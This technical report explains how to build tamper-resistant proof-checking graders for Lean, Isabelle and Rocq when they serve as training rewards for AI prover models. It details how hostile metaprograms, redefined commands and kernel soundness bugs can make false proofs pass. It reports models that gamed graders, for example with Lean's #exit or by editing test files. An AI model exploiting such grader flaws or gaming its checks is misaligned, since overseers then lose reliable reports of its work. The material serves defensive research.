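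Mark Adams, who wrote the small system HOL Zero, objected that the ratings left out the display of theorems and the risk of a "trojan horse" kernel. In a system whose proof scripts are ordinary programs, a script could define its own module with the same name and functions as the kernel. Later code would call the imitation, and the real kernel's protections wouldn't apply. HOL Zero copies strings at the boundary of its kernel and disables OCaml's function for bypassing the type checker. Adams offered $100 to anyone who could still break it.

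Wenzel's list doesn't include Lean, whose reference kernel is written in C++. He gave HOL Light's language, OCaml, one plus instead of none because it is safer than C or C++. While testing a verified compression library with automatically generated inputs, the blogger kirancodes found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, an error in which a program accesses memory outside the space set aside for it. The overflow shows that a verified program still depends on the unverified code that runs it, but not that anyone could corrupt a proof this way.

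### What the `thm` type does and doesn't prevent

Isabelle's protected type `thm` stops both faulty tactics and hostile ML code from making up a theorem, as long as the ML compiler and runtime enforce the types. Lean's counterpart is the environment, the data structure that holds all accepted declarations. In a Lean chat, Böving and MohanadAhmed (2023) discussed how it had fallen short of the LCF design, because a public function had let metaprograms build an environment containing false theorems that the kernel had not checked. Lean's developers made the function private, but the current guide still warns about low-level functions that add unchecked theorems.

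The `thm` type doesn't limit what ML code can do with the kernel's legitimate functions. Some of these add axioms or register oracles, and ML code can call them without the `axiomatization` or `oracle` command. Comparing the lists of axioms and running `thm_oracles` would reveal this, provided that both audits still work as intended.

ML code can also interfere with the audits. It can change Isabelle's syntax and printing rules so that a genuine theorem looks like a different one. The audit theory `Check` imports the submission and inherits its ML definitions, so a function name in `Check` may no longer refer to the function the grader's author meant. This is the same problem as a redefined `+`, but in the audit's code.

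The `thm` type has no effect outside the logic, so a program can overwrite the grader's record of the result without producing a false `thm`. In September 2026 Makarius listed minor improvements of "kernel integrity" among the changes in a test release of Isabelle2026. Such improvements can make it harder to forge a theorem from within ML, but they can't protect a file that the Isabelle process has permission to change.

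### Sharing a process with Lean's kernel

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault that let a malicious metaprogram running beside the kernel make it accept a proof of any statement, including False. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, Patrick Hulin discovered the fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fault concerned free variables. When a mathematician writes "let n be a natural number", n stands for an unspecified number until the argument ends. Lean uses free variables in the same way while it builds a proof. Before it finishes the declaration, Lean has to turn each one into a bound variable, which belongs to a "for all n" or to a function of n. A free variable left in the finished declaration refers to nothing there.

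Lean's kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained leftover free variables, but it skipped this check for `opaque` declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. Ordinary tools don't leave such variables behind, but a metaprogram running in the same process can build a declaration in memory that contains them and pass it directly to the kernel. The fix extended the check to opaque declarations.

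Lean's developers don't regard the fault as a new way to attack the system, because a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process already has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. Fixing the fault doesn't make it safe to trust the result from a process that has run hostile code. Even a faultless kernel wouldn't, because the code could avoid calling it.

In an earlier Lean discussion (Adjedj and Ullrich, 2023), Adjedj proposed that metaprograms should be able to add declarations only through a function that has the kernel check them first. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, answered that running metaprograms in the same process is "inherently problematic for absolute soundness". Adjedj's rule would have closed the most obvious gap, but Hulin's fault later showed that a declaration can be harmful even when the kernel checks it.

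Comparator exports the finished proof and checks it in another process. The fault didn't affect this check, probably because the export format has no way to write a free variable. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announced the repair of Kumar's fault. Comparator did not stop that one, because Kumar's malformed data type was part of the exported proof and so reached the second process as well.

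Both kinds of fault are common enough to matter. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five definite soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Three of them didn't affect users of Comparator, so separating the processes would have blocked those three before anyone knew about them. The other two did affect Comparator users.

### Keeping code out of the submission

The simplest defence is to refuse any submission that contains general-purpose code, but a reader may miss such code. Adams pointed out in 2015 that obfuscated code can write a new source file while it runs and then load it, so the forbidden function never appears in the text that a reader or a search program examines. Some participants in the Isabelle debates thought that a reader could spot such code. Among them was Ken Kubota, who later argued that authors know whether they are using regular proof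 commands or a hack in ML or OCaml, and that such hacks are easy to identify in the script.

Adams's objection rules out searching for dangerous functions, but it doesn't apply to a grader that forbids code altogether, because then nothing can write the second file. The grader needs an allowlist of commands, as it does for axioms, because code can define new ones. For example, a short ML file in a mailing-list exchange between Weidner and Bulwahn defines two Isabelle commands, `test` and `test_params`, and a reader can't tell from the names what they do.

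The grader should apply the allowlist to parsed commands, but a proof file can change its own grammar. In Lean, notation defined on one line affects how Lean parses the next. The grader therefore has to proceed one command at a time:

1. Parse the next command with the grammar in force at that point.
2. Check the command, and everything nested in it, against the allowlist.
3. Run the command only if it passes, then continue with the next one.

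A grader that inspects a file's commands only after running the whole file has already run the code. Model-written files that the submission imports also need to be inspected before they run.

The three systems need different lists. For an Isabelle proof body, the list has to cover proof methods and their options as well as commands, because the permitted command `apply` can call the `tactic` method, which runs ML. Proof authors can still define their own methods in Eisbach, an Isabelle language for combining existing methods without writing ML.

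In Rocq, ProsaBuddy permits only proof steps and queries, which already excludes plugins from the proof body. `Redirect` needs separate handling because it is a prefix to another command. A filter that checks only the command after the prefix may accept a harmless query and so let `Redirect` write a file. The grader should fix the set of installed plugins and reject `Declare ML Module` in submissions. Banning all plugins would be impractical because even Rocq's standard tactic language is a plugin.

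A Lean allowlist should exclude `run_tac` inside proofs, as well as commands that evaluate code or define syntax, macros or tactics. This rules out some honest work, because large Lean projects often include their own small tactics. The loss is small when the task is to prove one theorem with an existing library.

Safe subsets of this kind predate prover models. In the 2015 thread, Burkhart Wolff described a white paper for EURO-MILS, a project that was seeking a security certificate for the operating system PikeOS based on Isabelle proofs. The paper excluded axioms, obfuscated text, and the risky way of declaring and defining constants. Wolff also supported a switch that would restrict an Isabelle session to constructs believed to be safe. Holger Blasum, who worked on the same project, reported that Isabelle's own base library used the excluded commands. A grader avoids this problem by applying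 its allowlist only to the submission and trusting a fixed copy of the library.

### Containing code that has to run

For some tasks, the grader can't ban code from submissions. An agent that develops a whole Lean library may need to write new tactics, and an agent that maintains a Rocq plugin has to compile it. In these cases, the grader has to assume that the submitted code controls the process that checks it.

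Some services accept this risk for speed. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation for the AI company's fast Lean checker, states that the tool trusts the Lean environment and that a creative adversary can use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof appear valid. The company doesn't expect to change this and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code. This is a sensible choice for people checking their own work but a poor one for a training reward, because a model can come upon the same exploits during training and be rewarded for repeating them.

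An older edition of the Lean developers' guide gave proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as examples of high-risk settings, and the current edition adds "unaligned AI".

A grader that must run untrusted code can divide the work as follows:

1. Start a new sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, with read-only copies of the task and the library.
2. Build the submission there under an account without special privileges or network access, and with limits on time and memory.
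3. Stop every process in the sandbox and copy out only the finished proof.
4. Let a separate program, which has run none of the submission's code, check the proof and record the result.

The network ban prevents the code from contacting the grading server or fetching further instructions. The command that Lean's documentation recommends for running Comparator blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Otherwise, code in the sandbox might get a program outside it to act on its behalf. The documentation also requires that nobody has compiled the submission on the machine beforehand, since an earlier build could have altered the trusted file and made Comparator look for a different theorem.

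Reusing one process for many submissions is risky for the same reason, since code in one submission could affect the verdict on the next. An operator may still want to do this because loading a large library takes time. A safer way to save that time is to load the library once in a clean process, check each submission in a fresh copy of that process, and discard the copy afterwards.

With Rocq, the grader must also control where compiled code comes from. Rocq searches the current directory for OCaml code before the directories named on the command line, so the model should not be able to place compiled files there. The grader should itself set environment variables such as `ROCQLIB` and `ROCQRUNTIMELIB`, which determine where Rocq looks for its library and plugins.

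The sandbox's exit status and printed messages can justify rejecting a submission, because a model normally gains nothing by faking a failure, but they can't justify accepting one. The program outside the sandbox has to make the decision to accept, and for that it needs the proof in a form it can read as data.

An outside program can recheck Rocq's compiled files and Lean's exported proofs. Isabelle normally produces no equivalent. A saved Isabelle image isn't a substitute, because it contains the submission's compiled ML code along with its theorems, and loading the image into a new process loads that code too. Keeping ML out of the submission is therefore much more important in Isabelle than it would be if an outside program could recheck the result. If a task requires new ML code, a person should review it and add it to the trusted library before the model's proofs can use it.

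## Rechecking the proof in a separate program

A grader that has copied a finished proof out of the sandbox can check it again with a program that never ran the submission's code. This protects against code that tampered with the first process. The second program can still accept a false proof if its kernel has a bug. In 2026, people using AI models found such bugs in Rocq, in Lean's official kernel and in two alternative kernels for Lean.

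### What a recheck needs

If a Lean metaprogram adds the theorem n + 1 = n to the environment without calling the kernel, later proofs in that process can cite it, and `#print axioms` may list nothing. A recheck recomputes the stored term's type, finds that the term doesn't prove n + 1 = n, and rejects it. It also rejects a wrong proof added while `debug.skipKernelTC` was on, or one that a hostile plugin wrote into a compiled Rocq file.

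However, a kernel has no information about which theorem was assigned or which axioms are permitted. A file that proves `True` under the name `n_plus_one` passes a recheck, and so does a correct derivation from an added axiom. The grader therefore also needs a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms.

The proof should be in a format that can't contain executable code. A Lean `.olean` file can contain compiled programs as well as proofs, and importing the file can run those programs. Lean's export format is a text file that lists only declarations and their terms, so a checker can read it without running anything the model wrote.

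### Rocq: the same kernel in a fresh process

Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk`, type-checks compiled `.vo` files and everything they depend on, without running any tactics. A `.vo` file is a dump of OCaml data structures, which a hostile plugin could have forged, so `rocqchk` also checks that the data has the expected shape.

`rocqchk` doesn't compare the theorem with the task, but it can be combined with the earlier file `Check.v`, which compiles only if the submitted theorem has the type `Task.target`:

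1. Run `rocqchk` on `Submission.vo`.
2. In a clean process, compile `Check.v` against `Submission.vo` and the grader's own copy of `Task.vo`.
3. Run `rocqchk` on `Check.vo` and read its report.

If the files are in a directory named `grading`, the last command looks like this:

```
rocqchk -silent -o -R grading Grading grading/Check.vo
```

The option `-o` prints a summary of everything that `rocqchk` loaded. The summary lists axioms and, under separate headings, the definitions that rely on a disabled universe, termination or positivity check. Because it covers every loaded file, it can name axioms that the theorem doesn't use. Palmskog (2023), in *make validate axioms*, describes a file whose only line imported a standard module about equality. The checker, then called `coqchk`, reported:

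```
* Axioms:
    Coq.Logic.Eqdep.Eq_rect_eq.eq_rect_eq
```

Gaëtan Gilbert suggested the option `-norec`, which checks a file without rechecking its dependencies, but the axiom stayed on the list. Matthieu Sozeau, another Rocq developer, replied that Palmskog probably wanted a check like `Print Assumptions`, for one particular definition.

A grader can use both `Print Assumptions` and `rocqchk`. Running `Print Assumptions` in the clean process lists the axioms that the target theorem depends on. Comparing the `rocqchk` summary with one for the same imports without the submission shows whether the submission added an axiom or turned off a check anywhere.

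By default, `rocqchk` also rechecks the libraries that a file imports, which wastes time if thousands of submissions use the same ones. The grader can check the libraries once and then pass them with `-admit`, which makes `rocqchk` load them without rechecking. After that, the checking time depends mainly on the submission's own proof terms. A proof that took hours of tactic search may have a short term that is quick to check, but checking a proof by reflection means repeating its computation.

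The main weakness of `rocqchk` is that it shares much of its code with Rocq. It has its own code for reading files and going through modules, but it calls Rocq's kernel library to type-check terms, compare them and test recursive functions. Running in a fresh process protects it from anything that went wrong in the original session. For example, it should reject the false proof in CVE-2026-72714, which relies on a universe setting left over from earlier in the file. But if the kernel's rule for recursive functions is wrong, `rocqchk` applies the same wrong rule.

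The MetaRocq project has written a type checker for much of Rocq's core language and proved it correct in Rocq. That proof assumes that accepted recursive functions terminate, so it doesn't show that the guard check is right.

### Lean: Comparator and other kernels

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. It matters most when nobody knows the answer in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used it in *FrontierMath Erdős* to grade attempts at 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

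The model worked in a container with full shell access, and only its Lean source text left that container. Comparator ran in another container with a clean copy of Lean. Neither container had network access. Comparator then took these steps:

1. It compiled the trusted statement and the submission separately, each in a sandbox that restricted where code could write.
2. It compared the two statements and every declaration they depended on. A submission that redefined + would fail here.
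3. It rejected any axiom other than Lean's standard three.
4. It replayed the whole submission through Lean's kernel, without relying on anything from the model's own compilation.

The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, so their statement that "an accepted proof is a proof" is too strong. The kernel in step 4 is the same program that checks proofs during ordinary compilation, so a malformed proof that exploits a kernel bug can pass both checks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), an external checker such as nanoda can help with bugs that survive export.

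nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, reads Lean's export files and has a configurable policy on axioms. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, a page on the public site that compares Lean kernels, describes it as an independent checker. The site's entry for lean4lean, *Checker "lean4lean"*, is more cautious. It explains that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, so "it's not really an independent implementation".

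lean4lean has a different advantage. It is written mostly in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, reports correctness proofs for parts of the kernel and a soundness bug that this work uncovered. The proofs don't yet cover inductive types, the general form of data types such as `nat`, which are among the most complicated parts of Lean's kernel.

The site lists more kernels than a grader can count as independent checks. For instance, *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda that adds a shortcut for comparing terms, and its developers don't intend it for production use. By contrast, *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch in Rust, which checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 36.8 minutes with 6.3 GB of memory. A second check is therefore practical even for very large developments, though perhaps not for every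 attempt in a training run.

The site also tests kernels on false proofs. *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a proof of False that several versions of the official kernel accepted, up to 4.33.0. Of 18 entries, 14 reject it, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The old official version 4.28.0 and an entry named `parse-only` accept it. One entry crashes, and another declines to give a verdict. A grader has to treat a crash or a refusal as a failure to verify, since neither is evidence for the theorem. The 14 rejections come from the versions now on the site, so they don't show how many kernels would have caught the proof when it was new.

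### Isabelle: run the source again

The usual recheck in Isabelle is a clean batch build. The grader discards the saved images of the model's theories and runs `isabelle build` on a fresh copy of the source. This removes anything that depended on an interactive session, but the build uses the same kernel and reruns any ML code in the source, so the recheck is useful only if the grader has already excluded such code.

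A checker in another process needs proof terms, which Isabelle records only on request. These terms belong to Pure, the small logic in which Isabelle defines all its other logics. Stübinger (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Theorem Prover Lab* that HOL consists of axioms and definitions on top of Pure, and that nothing about it is built into Isabelle. A checker for Pure therefore needs only a few rules.

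Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf published such a checker in 2021. They defined Pure and its proof terms inside Isabelle/HOL, wrote an executable checker and proved that it accepts only what Pure's rules allow. They then ran it on the proofs in a range of theories. Isabelle's own kernel checked the correctness proof, so someone who doubts the kernel still has to rely on it once, though a kernel bug would matter only if it affected this particular proof. A larger limitation is that a proof-term checker receives definitions as axioms, so a circular definition like Kunčar and Popescu's would presumably pass unless another program checked the definitions.

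Nipkow and Roßkopf describe their checker as inefficient, and the proof terms are large. Isabelle's `HOL-Proofs` build target records these terms for the main library, but users don't normally build the big libraries on top of it this way. Exporting proofs to Dedukti, a checker designed to read proofs from several systems, has the same problem because it starts from the same terms. An independent recheck is realistic for a short theorem that needs only the main library, but much less so for one that relies on a large analysis library.

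Another option is to prove the result again in a different proof assistant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial maps, which came out of work with the model Claude Fable. Lean verifications appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map in Isabelle/HOL. A bug would have to exist in two unrelated kernels to affect both results. The rechecking was quick because the counterexample is a concrete map whose properties a proof assistant can calculate, but most theorems would need a long new proof.

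### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in Rocq and in three Lean kernels. The experiment took about 72 hours. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Stérin cautioned that the model had better hints for Rocq, so the numbers don't measure which system is safer. Later events also make Lean's zero less impressive. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 and 4.34.0, from August and September, together list eight definite soundness faults, at least five of which people found with AI help. The official kernel in Lean 4.28.0 already accepted the false proof in the `proj-of-stuck-prop` test. Given Lean's roughly monthly releases, that version dates from early 2026. One model's failure to find such a bug in the time available in March is weak evidence about what the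 next model would find.

In August, several Rocq bugs appeared in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Two of them concern the guard check, which is meant to ensure that recursive functions terminate. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026) describes a mistake in how Rocq handles mutually recursive functions nested inside another recursive function. The guard check must determine which of their parameters stay the same from call to call, but it checked only each function's calls to itself and ignored calls to the others in the group. A parameter could therefore grow while Rocq still treated it as small. The result is a number equal to its own successor, which contradicts basic arithmetic.

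Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) describes a function that passes itself as an argument to another function, which then calls it on a value that isn't smaller. Rocq detects this call when the other function is an ordinary definition, because it unfolds the definition, but it missed the call when the other function was recursive. This made it possible to define a type equal to its own negation, much like the type `bad` that the positivity check rules out.

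Neither proof needs an axiom, a plugin or a disabled check, and `Print Assumptions` prints "Closed under the global context" for both. A grader can stop CVE-2026-72714 by banning the universe setting, but these two bugs use only nested recursive functions, which appear in many legitimate developments. Limiting the model to a proof body doesn't help, since a Rocq proof can contain recursive functions. `rocqchk` very probably accepts both proofs too, because it uses the kernel's guard check.

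Rocq 9.2.0 and later versions fix these bugs. CVE-2026-72703 had been present since Coq 8.20. Operators who rely on a Linux distribution for updates may have to wait. Fedora's tickets on these bugs date from 24 August, but the corrected packages for CVE-2026-72705 reached the stable repositories of Fedora 45 and 44 only on 6 and 7 October. During those six weeks, anyone, including a model with web access, could read a description of the bug.

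The catalogue entries don't list who found the bugs. Some may be among the seven that Opus 4.6 found, so adding the two counts could count those bugs twice.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Rocq's checker shares its kernel's faults by design. Kumar's false refutation of the Collatz conjecture is more troubling for rechecking, because it passed two kernels written by different people in different languages. De Moura explained how this happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

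The official kernel's fault was in its handling of nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes each contain a list of trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for each of these. The container can be something other than a list, and it may have a parameter that none of its constructor fields mention. The kernel left such a parameter out of the auxiliary type and never checked what the author had supplied for it, so an expression with the wrong type could go undetected. Lean's source language would have caught the error, so the author had to use a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

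nanoda did inspect that expression. But it had an unrelated bug in handling projections, which are expressions that extract one field from a structure: it didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The expression that the official kernel skipped was one that nanoda looked at and wrongly accepted.

Kumar published the proof on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the Lean bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported, a week before Gopinathan's report, so Kumar's proof passed nanoda only in a slightly outdated version.

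Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance and believes the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

De Moura concludes that "checking with an independent kernel still works", since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This is right for accidental errors, because an honest author is very unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both kernels with the same proof. But an attacker who has found a bug in each kernel only has to combine them, so a second kernel makes an attack more work without making it as unlikely to succeed as an accidental error.

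lean4lean would not have been a reliable third opinion here. Its handling of inductive types is a port of the official code, and it had the same fault. A grader that ran all three kernels with the week-old nanoda might have accepted the refutation.

### Three more routes to False

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three further ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models and reported them. They require a deliberately constructed input, so they are a much greater risk to graders than to people compiling their own work.

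One fault was in the kernel's record of past comparisons. When the kernel found two terms equal, it grouped them and treated every member of a group as equal. After finding a = b and b = c, it therefore accepted a = c without testing it. But the kernel's direct test misses some equalities, so it could reject a = c when tested directly and accept it after the other two comparisons. A crafted file used this difference to make the kernel generate inconsistent rules for a data type. An OpenAI agent built two separate exploits from this fault.

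Another bug was in the kernel's test for whether a type is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, one proof could yield true and another false, and true would have to equal false. When the kernel couldn't finish computing whether a type was a proposition, it treated the type as not a proposition instead of rejecting the term. This let an attacker extract data from a proof.

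The third was in Lean's runtime, outside the logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none remain. The 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this corruption to produce a proof of False.

For these three faults and Kumar's, the published accounts give this picture of the alternative kernels:

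| Fault in official Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested data type | Not affected, but an older version had another bug that let Kumar's proof through | Affected |
| Memory of past comparisons | Rejects both exploits | Not reported |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Reference counter | Not affected | Runs on the affected runtime |

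Each alternative kernel was vulnerable to at least one of the four faults. Running both alongside the official one would probably have stopped each fault taken individually, provided nanoda was up to date. Although lean4lean is a port, it helped with one fault that nanoda shared.

Lean's developers also added checks that don't correspond to a known exploit. The kernel now type-checks the rules it generates for data types and, by default, does not compute whole numbers larger than 128 MB. Lean also requires version 6.3.0 or newer of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. GMP is part of the trusted base of any kernel that uses it.

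### Many kernels or a smaller one?

De Moura and Paulson draw different lessons from the Collatz case. De Moura wants many independent kernels that check one another, and Lean's developers have promised to invest in more of them. In a Machine Logic post on the case, Paulson asks why so much has to be in the kernel. Isabelle builds data types and recursive functions outside its kernel, so a mistake there normally makes the construction fail instead of producing a false theorem.

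The bugs of 2026 mostly support Paulson's view of where the danger is. Kumar's bug was in data types, and the two Rocq advisories concern the test for recursive functions. The faulty cache of comparisons and the test for propositions are part of how Lean's kernel computes with terms and treats proofs as equal. Isabelle's kernel has none of these components. *Lean4Lean* gives a similar account of Lean's history. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers added large-number arithmetic, nested data types and built-in projections to make the kernel faster, and these additions introduced soundness bugs.

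Removing features from the kernel means that each use of a data type or recursive function needs more inference steps. Lean's kernel already omits one such feature, the guard check, so the two Rocq bugs have no direct counterpart in Lean.

A smaller kernel doesn't prevent every fault. The overflow in Lean's reference counter would be just as dangerous under the simplest logic, and Isabelle depends on Poly/ML in the same way. An independent kernel on a different runtime catches such a fault. Kunčar and Popescu's contradiction came from Isabelle's check on definitions, and a small set of inference rules did not prevent it. Isabelle also isn't the best example of a small kernel, since Wenzel rated HOL Light well ahead of it in 2015.

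The two remedies work better together, because a smaller kernel is easier to rewrite from scratch, so more independent kernels can exist. Lean's developers have begun to combine the ideas in `lean-inductive-models`, which translates data types into simpler constructions and checks those. According to the release notes for 4.34.0, it catches both exploits of the faulty memory of comparisons. Running it as an extra check can give existing Lean proofs some of the benefit of Paulson's design without changing the official kernel.

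Rocq is in a weaker position than Lean because its kernel contains a complicated guard check and its standard recheck, `rocqchk`, runs the same code. A grader that accepts Rocq proofs would gain more protection from a second implementation of the guard check than from another run of `rocqchk`.

Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the soundness of a kernel is a claim about every possible input, so no number of rejected false proofs can establish it. They mention independent checkers, small kernels and proving the kernel correct. lean4lean and the checker by Nipkow and Roßkopf are steps toward the last of these. Candle, a version of HOL Light, goes further because its correctness proof extends to the machine code. Such a proof would cover a fault like the one in Lean's reference counter, but people would have to give up Lean's or Rocq's libraries to use Candle.

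Paulson has long thought soundness bugs matter less than people fear. When Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL, Paulson replied that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug, but had often seen it spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The people behind that work were trying to prove true things. Training, however, pushes a prover model towards whatever earns a reward, and the 2026 experiments show that models can now find kernel bugs when asked to.

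Stérin's experiment didn't include Isabelle, and nobody seems to have published an AI bug hunt in Isabelle since. Paulson writes that, for all he knows, someone will discover a "new and monstrous bug" in Isabelle tomorrow. A fair test would give a current model the same time and equally good hints for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. It would also have to forbid ML code in the Isabelle files, so that the model looks for errors in the kernel instead of ways around it.

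## Combining the checks into a training reward

A training run needs one score per attempt, and the safest rule is to give a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. The order of the checks also matters, because a run may produce millions of attempts, most of which fail, and because building an Isabelle or Lean file can run code that the grader should have rejected first.

### An acceptance procedure for each system

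For a task in which the model writes one proof and the rest of the file stays fixed, the procedure looks like this:

| Step | Rocq | Isabelle | Lean | Counts as failure | Run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the text | Allowlist of proof steps and queries | Allowlist of commands, proof methods and options | Allowlist, applied one command at a time | Anything outside the list, or a change to protected text | Every sample |
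| 2. Build in a sandbox | `rocq compile -q` | `isabelle build`, with `quick_and_dirty` and `skip_proofs` off | `lake build` | Error, crash or timeout | Samples that pass step 1 |
| 3. Compare the statement | `Check.v` against the compiled `Task.v` | ML code in a trusted theory | Comparator | Different statement, or no theorem of that name | Every sample that builds |
| 4. Audit the assumptions | `Print Assumptions` | `Thm_Deps.all_oracles` and `Theory.all_axioms_of` | `#print axioms` | Anything outside the allowlist, or output the grader can't parse | Every sample that builds |
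| 5. Recheck | `rocqchk -o` in a clean process | Second build from source | Comparator's replay through the kernel | Error, crash or timeout | Samples that pass step 4, before they earn a reward |
| 6. Use another checker | MetaRocq's checker, for the part of the language it covers | Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker, for short theorems | nanoda | Any result except acceptance | A random selection in training, and all published results |

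Steps 3 and 4 take little time once a file has built. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* audited the axioms of every accepted proof, even though this needed a second compile each time. A trusted file that imports the finished result avoids that extra work.

In Lean, Comparator covers steps 3 to 5 in one run. It needs a file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) calls this a challenge file, and a training set normally already contains one for every problem. In Isabelle, step 5 only repeats step 2 with the same kernel, so an operator can reserve it for published results.

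The grader should record which step each sample failed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives such counts for its cheating and repaired models, out of 1,024 samples each:

| Samples that passed | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and a check of the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Both, and an inspection of the file's structure | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model looks far better when only the first two checks are applied. One of its tricks was `#exit`, a command that makes Lean ignore the rest of the file, including the theorem. The repaired model cheated less often, but it still had 203 samples that only the last check rejected.

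### Why one forgery in 10,000 matters

Call a submission that obtains a false acceptance a forgery. How strongly training reinforces it depends on the other attempts at the same problem. Many developers train provers with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which gives attempt i in a group of G attempts this advantage:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

Here r_i is the attempt's reward and `std` is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the model towards the attempt, and a negative one pushes it away. If k attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). The following groups of 16 are illustrative:

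| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Each accepted attempt | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable statement, 8 real proofs | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Unprovable statement, 1 forgery | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| Unprovable statement, no forgery | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

The single forgery gets almost four times the advantage of a real proof in the first group. Errors in the training problems are more harmful than they look because an unprovable statement can never teach the model anything useful about proving. Either all attempts fail and there is no update, or the update favours a forgery.

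Part of the effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. Without it, the two advantages would be +0.94 and +0.5, a ratio of less than two.

Suppose that one sample in 10,000 is a forgery. A test on 1,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of containing no forgeries, but a million training samples would contain about 100. Runs of this size are realistic. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a Lean prover on 9,600 problems with 32 samples each. One pass produces 307,200 samples, which would include about 31 forgeries at this rate.

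A large advantage doesn't guarantee that the model will repeat the forgery. He et al. ranked the samples for each problem by how likely the original model was to write them, then looked at which correct proofs had become more likely after training. GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. They treat this as a flaw and reduce the reward for common correct proofs by up to 25% to correct it. That makes sense if the grader is perfect, as they assume Lean is, but with a faulty grader it would also favour rare forgeries.

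Gupta and Joshi describe more direct evidence from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built graders that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. The damage depended on the feature's advantage multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start. One loophole cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, which worked only half the time, had no such effect because honest answers earned more reward. When a statement is unprovable, no honest answer can compete with a forged proof for reward.

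Forgeries may also cluster on particular problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight language-model answers and found that a grader's errors within a group were correlated. If the same holds for proofs, the average forgery rate will hide a few problems that have many forgeries.

### Zero reward or a penalty

When the grader detects a forgery, it can give a reduced reward, no reward or a negative reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested reduced rewards. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value, but they could also edit the file that tested the answer. An honest solution earned 1, a failure 0 and a cheat 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Without a penalty, one model cheated on 96% of problems. All three penalties brought this below 20%, larger ones worked better,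 and the model kept improving at the real task. Prompts that forbade editing the tests reduced cheating faster but badly damaged honest performance.

Reducing the reward for a detected forgery wouldn't help on an unprovable statement. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of a lone positive reward cancels out. A forgery with a reward of 0.25 among 15 failures still gets an advantage of +3.9. The penalties in *Countdown-Code* probably worked because the same groups included honest solutions with a reward of 1. For proofs, the reward for a detected forgery has to be 0 or less.

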